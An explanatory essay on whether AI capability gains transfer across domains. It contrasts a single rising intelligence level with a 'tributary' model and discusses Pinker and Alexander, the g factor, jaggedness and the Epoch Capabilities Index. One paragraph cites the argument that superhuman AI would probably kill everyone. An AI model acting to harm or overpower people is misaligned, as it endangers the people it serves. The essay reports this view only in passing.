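# Why AI capability gains may not transfer across domains: the tributary model versus a single general intelligence level

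## What are the two views of AI progress, and where do they disagree?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved much faster at mathematics and computer programming than at most other kinds of work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, once rated its models as good at grade-school mathematics. Three years later they solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had defeated mathematicians since the 1930s, in 88 hours, as The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) recounts. Meanwhile long-distance trucking employs slightly more people than it did a decade ago, as the economist Noah Smith points out in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*

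Researchers and commentators disagree about what gains like these imply for other tasks. Some think AI has a single general level of intelligence, and that as it increases, AI will become capable of one kind of task after another until it can do every kind. Others think AI improved quickly at code and mathematics because of features particular to those fields, so gains there may not carry over to other work. On the first view, AI proving a famous theorem is evidence about when it will be able to run a firm's accounts, while on the second it may be very little evidence.

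### How a model comes by its abilities

Most of the systems at issue are large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Developers build them in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next word or fragment in a very large and varied collection of text and other data. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the correct continuations slightly more likely. The collection mixes recipes, court rulings and computer programs, and the model learns something from each.

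The training that follows is narrower. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems itself. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that training then makes the chains of reasoning that reached a correct answer more likely and the failures less likely, and the process repeats. When an automatic check decides which attempts were correct, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). At this stage the developer does choose what to teach, and much of the dispute is about how that choice affects the subjects left out.

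Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One well-known benchmark, GPQA, has PhD-level questions that a web search won't answer. In late 2024 some of the best models got about half of them right, according to Toner's 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. Benchmarks belong to domains, which are families of tasks that share subject matter and a way of judging success, such as coding, theorem proving and image understanding. A score shows how a model did on the questions in the test, and the two sides disagree largely about whether it also measures something broader.

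### One rising level

The best-known picture of a single level comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), whose paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* describes a "landscape of human competence". Arithmetic and rote memorization are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and abilities such as locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the high peaks. Advancing computer performance is water slowly flooding the landscape. The water covered the lowlands in the middle of the twentieth century, when machines replaced human calculators and record clerks, and had reached the foothills by 1998. Moravec expected it to cover the peaks "within another half century" if it kept rising at the same rate.

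Height on this map shows how good people are at a task, not how hard they find it. Moravec thought people are good at whatever has long mattered for survival. Walking across a cluttered room is therefore near a summit, even though it feels effortless, and long division, which feels like work, is in the lowlands.

In Moravec's metaphor, the water represented computing power, which he tried to measure. Robot vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to do the work of a human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that a whole human mind would require 100 million MIPS, which he expected home computers to reach before 2030. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for a human mind. Moravec found this plausible,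 supposing that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess.

But Deep Blue reached that figure only while playing chess, on chips designed for chess. Moravec put its general-purpose power at a thousand MIPS. In another essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, published by Edge, he calls such successes "isolated soundings" and the computers behind them "shallow bowls". The flood in his metaphor was general-purpose power, which programmers could apply to any task.

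Newer versions of the single-level view still place AI progress on a single scale but describe differently what it measures. Mike Brock, who rejects the idea in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, quotes two of them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which would mean that each tenfold increase in resources raises intelligence by about the same amount. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared successive OpenAI models to schoolchildren, with GPT-2 as a preschooler, GPT-3 as an elementary schooler, and GPT-4 as a smart high schooler.

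These share the single-level view, which holds that AI systems have one general level of ability and that tasks become solvable in order of difficulty as it rises. Two equally difficult tasks become solvable at the same time, whatever their subjects, so a forecaster needs to know only the AI's level of ability and a task's difficulty to predict whether the AI can do it.

### Many tributaries

The tributary model is a name for the rival view, which treats each domain as a stream in its own valley, with no shared water level. Capability in each domain depends on data, feedback that distinguishes good attempts from bad ones, and the systems engineers build around a model, such as tools for running the code it writes. Improving these inputs in one domain raises capability there but may not raise it in others.

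The domains that AI has changed most fit this description fairly well. Coding, mathematics and weather forecasting all have plentiful training data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers, as The Korea Times observes. Toner adds a less obvious factor, which is whether people can give the model the information the job requires. A codebase is text, so a programmer can paste it in. One of Toner's colleagues manages research finances at Georgetown, which involves several awkward web portals, guidance documents that are sometimes out of date, and people who need a phone call before they'll approve an exception. This isn't the most intellectually demanding work, but very little of it can be given to a model as text.

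Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and teacher of machine learning, takes a similar view in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, calling current progress "piecemeal and laborious". In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) defend the weaker claim that excellence at one type of task does not justify assuming broad capacity. A person could accept that claim without having a view on which abilities contribute to which others.

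The version of the tributary model worth debating is that a gain in one domain need not produce a gain in another. It applies most strongly after pretraining, when a developer adds training in some subjects and not others. The strictest version, in which gains never transfer between domains, is hard to defend for language models because pretraining improves capabilities across domains at once.

### Three claims that come apart

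People who argue about AI progress tend to conflate three claims. Correlation is the claim that scores in different domains rise together. Transfer is the claim that training in one domain improves performance in another. Coverage is the forecast that, with continued progress, AI will surpass humans at every task, including those where it now lags.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes all three claims within a few paragraphs of *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, his reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker's *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). Alexander writes that the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts (correlation). He adds that they often improved at these things without anyone trying to train the additional skills (transfer), and that if AI keeps improving, it should eventually pass people even at the things it is relatively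 bad at (coverage). He may be right about all three, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the next.

A model's scores in different subjects can be correlated even if gains in one subject don't transfer to the others. For example, a company might buy new coding, legal and medical data every year and train its new model on all of it. Each model would beat the last in all three subjects, so the scores would be almost perfectly correlated. But if the company stopped buying legal data, the legal score would stop rising.

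Training in one domain can improve performance in another even if models that score higher in one don't tend to score higher in the other. For example, two companies might start with identical models that score 40 in coding and 40 in medicine. One spends its whole budget on coding, which raises its model's coding score by 30 points and its medicine score by 5. The other does the reverse. The first model now scores 70 in coding and 45 in medicine, while the second scores 45 in coding and 70 in medicine. Training in each subject improved the other, but the model that is better at coding is worse at medicine.

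AI could surpass people in every domain even if gains don't transfer between domains and its abilities stay uneven. A developer could take up domains one at a time, building the data and checks for each and moving on once the model surpasses human experts. Progress in one domain wouldn't help in any other, and scores would vary widely at any given time, but by the end of the list AI would have surpassed people at everything. Toner expects AI abilities to stay very uneven, and says this is consistent with AI becoming better than humans at most or all things in the long run.

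Conversely, a model's scores in different domains might rise together, with plenty of transfer, and still level off. Suppose successive models score 50, 60, 65 and 67.5 on a task, with each gain half the size of the one before. If this pattern continues, scores will keep rising but stay below 70, so no model will match human experts who score 80.

Alexander grants that progress will level off eventually, but argues that nobody has a compelling reason to put the ceiling at any particular point, such as just below human ability. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks AI in general is about to stall. It is weaker support for coverage, which is a claim about every task and so is false if even one task has a low ceiling. The argument also assumes that improvement will keep reaching the lagging tasks, and someone who favours the tributary model would want to see that shown.

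### A worked example

To illustrate the disagreement with made-up numbers, suppose an older model and a newer one are tested on coding, theorem proving, image understanding and scheduling a family's summer camps. Toner mentions camp scheduling as a task that isn't very intellectually demanding but is awkward to set up a reward for. Neither model was trained on it.

| | Coding | Theorem proving | Image understanding | Camp scheduling (untrained) |
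|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| Newer model, single-level view | 70 | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Newer model, tributary model, extra training in coding and theorem proving | 70 | 60 | 20 | 25 |
| Newer model, tributary model, extra training in all three | 70 | 60 | 50 | 25 |

On the single-level view, a model's score in a domain is its general level minus the domain's difficulty. If the older model's level is 50, the four domains have difficulties of 10, 20, 30 and 25. The newer model scores 70 in coding, so its level must be 80. The forecaster then subtracts each of the other difficulties from 80 to predict the remaining scores, including 55 for camp scheduling, without considering how the model was trained.

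On the tributary model, which scores rise depends on which domains the developer trained. If the developer added training only in coding and theorem proving, those two scores rise and the rest stay the same. In the bottom row, the developer trained coding, theorem proving and image understanding, and the tributary model predicts the same scores in all three as the single-level view. Those three scores therefore can't distinguish the two views. The predictions differ only in the neglected domain, where the single-level view predicts 55 and the tributary model predicts 25.

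The actual result could easily fall between the two predictions. If the camp scheduling score were 40, the untrained domain would have gained 15 points while the trained ones gained 30, a ratio of one half. The pure single-level view predicts a ratio of 1, and the strict tributary model predicts 0. This ratio is the quantity that matters, but a chart of scores rising together doesn't show it. It is also hard to measure, because 30 points on one benchmark may be a far bigger improvement than 30 on another, and pretraining data is so broad that it is hard to be sure a domain is really untrained.

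### Jaggedness

On July 25, 2024, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, posted a note on social media titled *Jagged Intelligence*. He wrote that the best language models could solve complex mathematical problems but failed at some very dumb ones. One said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Another counted only two r's in "barrier". Models that could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers couldn't tell whether two circles overlapped. Karpathy contrasted this with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving skills are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood.

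The adjective "jagged" was in use before Karpathy's post. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to a mailing list on word origins, traces it to a 2023 field experiment that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, ran with colleagues. They described a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI can do some tasks but not others that seem just as hard. Mollick pointed out the earlier use three minutes after Karpathy posted, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the phrase.

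Jaggedness is the pattern in which a single AI system is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others that seem easier. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that by 2026 Karpathy thought some of the public disagreement came from people who had tried an outdated free chatbot arguing with people who used the newest models. A difference in ability between two systems is not evidence that either one is jagged.

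Specific examples of AI's weaknesses quickly become outdated. In late 2025 Mollick noted in *The Shape of AI* that very hard mathematics, until recently a well-known weakness, had moved inside the frontier, while relatively simple visual puzzles remained outside. By July 2026 Smith was writing that the last human advantages tend to disappear almost as quickly as anyone can identify them. This could reflect a rise in general intelligence, or, as the tributary model suggests, developers reading about each embarrassing failure and training it away. Karpathy did not think the gaps were fundamental, but he thought closing them would take more than scaling up.

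Jaggedness does not refute the single-level view. In Moravec's metaphor, the water is flat but the land under it has the shape of human competence, so at any moment the machine is far above people in the valleys and far below them on the peaks. A single level therefore produces a jagged profile when we measure it against people. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) stresses that the comparison is always with people.

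That paper proposes a way to put a number on it. For each task, take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ*, and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

The result, *z*, is the number of standard deviations the model scores above or below people. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the *z* values across all the tasks, where *z* is capped at a limit such as 3 so that one vastly superhuman skill can't dominate the index. A model that is equally good or equally bad at everything relative to people gets 0.

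Morris and colleagues compare two of Google's models on a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 on the puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored +2.29 and +0.47, and the index fell to 0.91. The gap narrowed, as the single-level view would suggest, but the mathematics score had little room to rise. The competition has only 15 questions, and the older model already averaged 13.2 correct. The newer one averaged 14.25, and a perfect score is about +2.50, so any progress on the puzzles was bound to shrink the index. The figures also don't show whether the puzzle score rose because the model improved generally or because Google had worked on visual reasoning.

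### What would count against each view

So one model's uneven performance can't settle the disagreement, and changes from one model to the next are more informative. It would be evidence against the single-level view if a new model improved sharply in the domains its developer trained but not in others where it had room to improve. Crossed rankings would also be evidence against it. Suppose one company's best model is far better than a competitor's at theorem proving but far worse at image understanding. A single general level can't explain both results, because the model with the higher level should lead in both domains. Small crossings are only noise, so the size of the gap matters.

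The strongest evidence against the tributary model would be a large gain in a domain for which nobody had supplied data, feedback or tools. The cleanest test would be to train a model further on mathematics alone and measure a skill remote from mathematics before and after. If that skill improves nearly as much as the mathematics does, gains transfer freely between domains, contrary to the tributary model. Alexander's remark about sonnets and forecasting describes something like this in existing models, but outsiders can rarely check what went into a commercial model, and "often without specific attempts" allows that developers deliberately sought some of the gains.

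Defenders of either view can explain away results that seem to contradict it. When AI keeps failing at a task, a defender of the single level can say the task was harder than anyone thought. When an untrained skill improves, a defender of the tributary model can look for some stretch of pretraining text that must have contributed to it. Either explanation may be correct in a given case. To show that it isn't just an excuse, defenders of the single level would have to rank tasks by difficulty before the results come in, and defenders of the tributary model would have to list what training improves each domain. Moravec did some of this in 1998, when he ranked theorem proving as easier for AI than hand-eye coordination, and AI did reach the level of mathematicians before that of truck drivers. But a defender of the tributary model would have made the same prediction, because proofs are text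 that a computer can check, unlike driving.

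## Is intelligence a quantity that an AI can have more or less of?

The single-level view makes sense only if intelligence is a quantity that AI systems can have more or less of. Steven Pinker has argued for years that it isn't, and Scott Alexander thinks it plainly is. In September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker on social media to a public debate about the dangers of AI. Pinker declined, calling such debates a spectator sport, and set out his case in an open letter instead.

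In the first of his four arguments, Pinker argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others, and that its abilities also depend on knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observation and experiment. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Pinker writes that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power, which they extrapolate from animals to dull humans, to smart humans, and on to a superintelligence that knows everything.

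Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point models will exceed human intelligence. He says he needs nothing more philosophical than that. He also points to Pinker's record. In a 2022 debate with Alexander, Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making blunders such as failing to add one trophy to two, but GPT-4 did the sum easily. In 2023 Pinker observed that models couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, a weakness that later models also overcame.

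That record should lower confidence in Pinker's forecasts. It is weaker evidence against his account of what intelligence is, because engineers who improve a mechanism can make it better at many problems at once. Pinker replied at length in November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), and maintained his position. Hollis Robbins's *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a satirical scorecard in Rand's voice, gives him a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir. When Alexander worries about a machine smarter than humans, Robbins has Rand ask what it would be smarter at.

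### The argument over a faster Einstein

Pinker had explained the idea more fully in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (June 2022), an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, so the same behaviour can be clever or stupid depending on the goal. A basketball strategy that wins games is a bad one for a team trying to lose. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers will build better and better gadgets but no all-purpose superintelligence. In his view, it doesn't matter whether the best self-driving system would also make a good babysitter.

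The definition is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because one mechanism can serve many goals. A language model uses the same weights to translate a letter, draft a contract and repair a program. How many goals a given mechanism can serve, and how well, is an empirical question.

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence and instead offered the example of a hypothetical AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Joined by equally fast copies of John von Neumann, Srinivasa Ramanujan and Jane Austen, it would soon be part of the leading intellectual force on Earth. Aaronson argued that nearly everyone would call that superintelligence, so whether people can build such a thing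 is a question for engineering, not philosophy.

Pinker answered that Einstein was not exceptional in many areas. He did poorly in quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he proposed a world government as the remedy for world conflict. Thinking faster would only have led him to the same proposal sooner. Pinker also doubted that speed would advance science much, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, and faster thinking does not shorten particle accelerator experiments or clinical trials. Suppose, for example, that each added unit of complexity doubles the number of theories to search. A searcher who works a thousand times as fast can then reach theories only about ten units more complex, because ten doublings multiply the number by 1,024.

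In the comments below the exchange, Aaronson objected that Pinker had changed the example. The simulated Einstein was already as good as the real one at finding shortcuts through the space of theories before Aaronson sped him up. The objection seems right. The example shows that a mind could be far beyond any human scientist even if nobody can define intelligence, though slow experiments would still limit what it could achieve in a year, as Pinker pointed out.

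But the example supports the single-level view less than it might seem to. Speeding up a whole brain speeds up everything it does, so the AI Einstein gets faster at physics and politics together. Developers improve real models in other ways, such as adding data, feedback and tools, which don't necessarily improve every ability together. The AI Einstein would also keep Einstein's uneven talents.

### Machines larger than people

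Alexander borrows an argument from *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a 2017 spoof by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues that purports to prove that no machine will ever be larger than a human. In his retelling, size is not a single quantity. Some people are tall and thin while others are short and fat. A snake may be dozens of feet long but only a few inches high, and a bubble has a large surface with almost nothing inside. It is therefore supposedly naive to call machines "bigger" than people, and more sophisticated to say that they extend in some dimensions and not others.

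Alexander argues that words like "bigger" and "smarter" are ambiguous when two things are close in size or intelligence, but useful when they are far apart. A cruise ship, for example, is clearly bigger than a person.

The spoof does refute one common argument, which goes from "intelligence has many dimensions and nobody knows how to weigh them" to "no machine can be more intelligent than a person". A cruise ship exceeds a person in length, height, width and weight. When one thing is ahead on every dimension, the weights don't matter, because any sensible way of combining the dimensions puts it first. The trouble comes when each of two things is ahead on something. Here are made-up scores for three models:

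| | Coding | Image understanding | Average, equal weights | Average, coding counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 73.3 |
| Model B | 60 | 75 | 67.5 | 65 |
| Model C | 20 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.3 |

A and B are both better than C whatever weights one chooses. Whether A is better than B depends on the weights, since B comes out ahead with equal weights but A does when coding counts double.

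When Alexander says that GPT-6 is better than GPT-2 in every way, he is making the cruise-ship comparison, and it is justified. Comparing today's AI with people is more like comparing A with B, since the models are far ahead at some things and behind at others. He expects this to become a cruise-ship comparison too, once AI passes people even at its weak tasks. That may happen, but the analogy with size can't show that it will, because something can grow in one dimension without growing in the others. Shipyards sometimes lengthen a cruise ship by cutting it in two and welding in a new middle section, which makes it no wider. The two views disagree about whether AI developers are improving only some abilities, as in this example, or all of them.

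Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, reply to critics that intelligence doesn't have to be a single number for there to be large gaps in it. Mice have a better sense of smell than humans, and nobody has a formula for combining smell with engineering, but humans can build traps that catch mice. So showing that intelligence isn't a single number doesn't show that AI is safe or that it will stay below human ability. But the possibility of a large gap isn't enough to infer progress in one domain from progress in another.

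### The general factor in people and animals

The best scientific case for a single quantity comes from human intelligence tests. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Psychologists have since found the same pattern across many tests. For example, people with large vocabularies also tend to be better at rotating shapes in their heads and remembering strings of digits. Spearman called what such scores have in common the general factor, or *g*. This single statistical dimension typically accounts for about 40 to 50% of the differences between people on a varied set of tests.

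The factor also depends little on the choice of tests. In *Just One g* (2004), Wendy Johnson and colleagues examined 436 adults who had each taken three large sets of tests, which different psychologists had designed on different principles. The general factors from the three sets correlated at 0.99 or higher, so they ranked people almost identically. Among humans, therefore, the choice of weights makes little difference.

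Pinker accepts *g*, but denies that it is a mechanism. He compares it to horsepower, a meaningful number that doesn't explain how a car moves. Many things contribute to *g*, such as the thickness of the brain's cortex and the speed of its nerve signals. This concedes more than it seems to, because horsepower is a quantity that cars have more or less of, and it helps predict how fast they accelerate. A forecaster can use a number without knowing what produces it. But the number may stop predicting well when the machinery changes. For example, horsepower is a poor guide to whether a sports car or a tractor will get across a muddy field.

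A general factor doesn't require a general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a general factor would appear if each test drew on a random selection of many small, unrelated abilities. Suppose there are 100 of these abilities, all equally important, and each test uses 50. Two tests will share 25 on average, half of what each one uses, so people's scores on them will correlate at about 0.5. Every pair of tests would correlate positively, so a statistician would find a general factor.

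*g* does not imply transfer either. *Putting Brain Training to the Test* (Owen et al., 2010) reported an experiment in which more than 11,000 people practised mental exercises online for six weeks. They got better at every exercise, but the researchers found no transfer to other tests, even tests of closely related skills. Humans have the best-documented general factor of any species, yet they can train one mental skill without raising the rest. Six weeks is short, and years of childhood schooling may produce more transfer, but the result is evidence against inferring transfer from correlated scores.

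Alexander argues that other animals also have *g*, citing studies of rats, primates and birds. The most directly relevant is the primate study by Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011). *The Evolution of Primate General and Cultural Intelligence* collected published reports of tool use, innovation, social learning, deception and the extraction of hidden food in 62 primate species. Species with many reports of one behaviour tended to have many of the others, after the researchers corrected for differences such as how much scientists had studied each species. A score combining these behaviours also rose with brain volume.

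Other animal evidence is narrower than Alexander suggests. In *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 36 species of mammals and birds and found that those with larger brains did better. But both tasks measured self-control. One, for example, tested whether an animal would go around to the open end of a transparent tube instead of bumping into the side nearest the food. The results therefore link brain size to self-control, but they aren't evidence that different abilities are correlated.

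A general factor within a species is different from one across species, and either could exist without the other. Spearman studied human children, while Reader and colleagues compared the averages of whole species. The comparison across species is probably closer to the case of AI, since successive models differ in size and design.

Alexander guesses that a model's intelligence depends on its size and the amount of its training data, much as an animal's depends on its number of neurons. He also cites a statistical study in which a single factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. If that holds up, machines have a general factor too, and the remaining question is where it comes from. In primates, natural selection shaped the whole animal, and a monkey that was good with tools but hopeless at everything else would have left few descendants. Nothing similar forces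 an AI company to keep its model's abilities in proportion, so it can spend its entire training budget on code if customers pay for code.

The writer Richard Hanania once suggested to Pinker that arguments over *g* may have primed people to imagine a single scale running across species and on to machines. Critics of *g* made poor objections, and people who saw through those objections perhaps came to believe more than the evidence supports. This is speculation about psychology, but there is a real gap in reasoning from people to machines. A person who can multiply eight-digit numbers without paper is probably clever in other ways, while a pocket calculator that can do the same is not.

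### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop this last point into a general theory. They define intelligence much as Pinker does, and add that it is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Intelligence therefore comes in degrees, but along an enormous number of dimensions. To turn these into one number, a researcher would have to list the kinds of task, decide how much each matters and add up the results. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible one would give something very different. They ask, for example, whether vision belongs in the total. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes a lot of sophisticated processing, but it has no obvious place on the same scale as solving word puzzles. Leaving vision out, however, would ignore a huge part of what human brains do.

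They call human-like patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and unfamiliar ones "strange intelligence". A dog's mind is fairly familiar to us, an octopus's less so, and an AI's least of all, because AI has a different architecture and never had to find food or a mate. They therefore expect AI's abilities to be uneven, sometimes within one domain.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can alter a photograph in ways no person would notice and make a classifier give an absurd answer, such as labeling a strawberry as a toy poodle. Critics have taken these mistakes as proof that the program never understood anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019), which found that classifiers making such mistakes respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. People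 have blind spots too, including optical illusions, and nobody concludes from these that humans lack general intelligence.

Their warning about single successes therefore applies to single failures too, so a sceptic can't use one ridiculous mistake to show that a model is stupid. Their example of a misleading success is the IQ test, on which language models already score above the human average. IQ scores correlate with other abilities in people, but we can't assume they do in a machine without checking.

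The objection about arbitrary weights is serious only if AI models' abilities correlate weakly, and philosophy can't establish whether they do. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge, a single scale discards more information when the abilities it combines are less correlated. If AI models' abilities correlated as strongly as people's test scores do, different formulas would produce much the same ranking, as they did for Johnson's 436 adults, and the lack of a reason to prefer one formula would hardly matter.

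They also predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as human and machine architectures differ. This doesn't follow from the rest of the theory, since an AI's abilities could stay very uneven, as Toner expects, even if its weakest ability surpassed the human level.

### Learning and doing

Some of the confusion comes from using "intelligence" to mean both being able to do things and being able to learn them. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell distinguish having many capabilities from being intelligent. They use "intelligence" to mean doing more with less, by finding ways to solve problems faster and with fewer resources. By that standard, a model that can do a thousand tasks because it studied a million examples of each might be very capable without being very intelligent.

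A reply from March 2026 describes human expertise as an archipelago of separate skills, which fits much of ordinary experience. For example, years of operating do little to improve a surgeon's violin playing. If human expertise is like this, an AI with separate abilities is less alien than the contrast with "general" human intelligence implies.

General aptitude (*g*) can exist alongside very specific expertise. Intelligence tests are designed to measure how readily someone handles unfamiliar problems. People with high scores tend to learn new jobs faster, but they still have to learn them.

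Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) applies this distinction between learning and competence to AI. People call a child intelligent for the ability to learn, and an expert intelligent for competence already acquired. A person has both, but AI development can separate them. The training process does most of the learning, and the product that customers use mainly does the task. A company could therefore use an extremely powerful and general training process to make many specialized systems. The separation is somewhat less clear in language models, which can learn a new task from a few examples in a user's request.

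Drexler's distinction allows for a possibility that the debate between Pinker and Alexander tends to hide, which is that learning ability might rise as a single level while competence follows a tributary pattern. Suppose that one generation of models needs 10,000 worked examples to learn to process insurance claims well, and the next needs 100. Learning has improved a hundredfold, but if nobody supplies even the 100 examples, the newer model may be no better at insurance claims than the older one. Forecasters would conclude that progress had not reached insurance if they looked only at the newer model's scores, or that the problem was solved if they looked only at its ability to learn.

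Researchers would also need more than scores as evidence, because scores alone don't show how much training went into them. They would need to give successive models the same small amount of training in a neglected domain and measure how much each one improves.

### Words and facts

Part of the disagreement is over the word "intelligence," which has no settled meaning. Mike Brock notes in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some 70 expert definitions, and no two quite agreed. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Somebody pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. A definition based on manipulating abstract concepts avoids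 that result, but it makes physicists the most intelligent people, and they don't run the world. Patel observes that power comes largely from the authority and trust that get other people to cooperate. Someone who switches between the two definitions can go from "AI is very good at mathematics" to "AI will get whatever it wants" without giving an argument.

Even with an agreed definition of intelligence, whether it is a quantity depends on what "quantity" means. Saying that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-2 requires only that the models can be ranked. Sam Altman's claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources requires a scale with meaningful intervals. As Brock argues, talk of intelligence increasing linearly means something only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence, and nobody has shown that they are. If three successive models have levels of 1,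 2 and 3, relabelling them 1, 4 and 9 keeps the order the same but makes steady progress look like acceleration. The shape of the curve is therefore a matter of choice unless something outside the scale, such as the length of the tasks each model can finish, favours one set of labels.

Pinker and Alexander could probably settle the verbal part of their dispute. Pinker could grant that GPT-6 beats GPT-2 at nearly everything, and Alexander could grant that neither model contains an essence of intelligence. They would still disagree about the future, because they have different expectations about whether training in one domain improves performance in others. Whether Alexander can extrapolate from proofs to bookkeeping depends on whether training on proofs makes a model better at bookkeeping, not on whether intelligence is a "thing" or how natural it is to call the newer model smarter.

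## How well does one number describe what AI models can do?

A single score can summarise AI models fairly only if their abilities rise and fall together. In the larger studies that have measured this, one number accounts for between two-thirds and four-fifths of the differences in models' benchmark scores, a stronger pattern than psychologists find in people. That number is a good guide to how a 2026 model compares with a 2023 model, but it is much less useful for judging which of two new models is better at a particular job.

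### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks are useful for comparing models only for a short time, because they are too hard for older models and too easy for newer ones. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, so their scores wouldn't show which is better. On an easy benchmark, the newest models all get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine many benchmarks into a single scale that covers a wider range of ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, bases its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on this method. The method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

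Each model *m* gets one number, its ability *C*. Each benchmark *b* gets two, a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is

score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*. If the model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. As ability rises, the score follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and nearly flat again close to 100%. The slope controls how steep the middle is. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep curve, because a model that can answer one of them can answer most of the others.

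Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.60)), or 83%. GPT-5, with an ability of 2.65, has a predicted score of 93%.

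On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, GPT-4's predicted score is 3% and GPT-5's is 65%. The same gain in ability adds 62 points on this benchmark and 10 on the earlier one, so a large gain on a single benchmark is poor evidence of a large gain in general ability.

To find the numbers, a program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible pairings. The program can still compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark if other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

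The formula assumes a single ability, so the program would assign every model one number even if abilities were unrelated. The existence of an ECI is therefore not evidence for the single-level view. The evidence is how well the formula predicts scores, and it predicts them fairly well. Its predictions account for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. This test is somewhat generous because the models' numbers were fitted to the same scores.

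A tougher test used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a human. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating ability to the logarithm of this length for about 60% of the models, then used it to predict the lengths for the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. But METR's tasks are mostly software, and the benchmarks behind the index lean toward mathematics and reasoning, so this doesn't show that the index would predict success at very different tasks.

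### What the index shows

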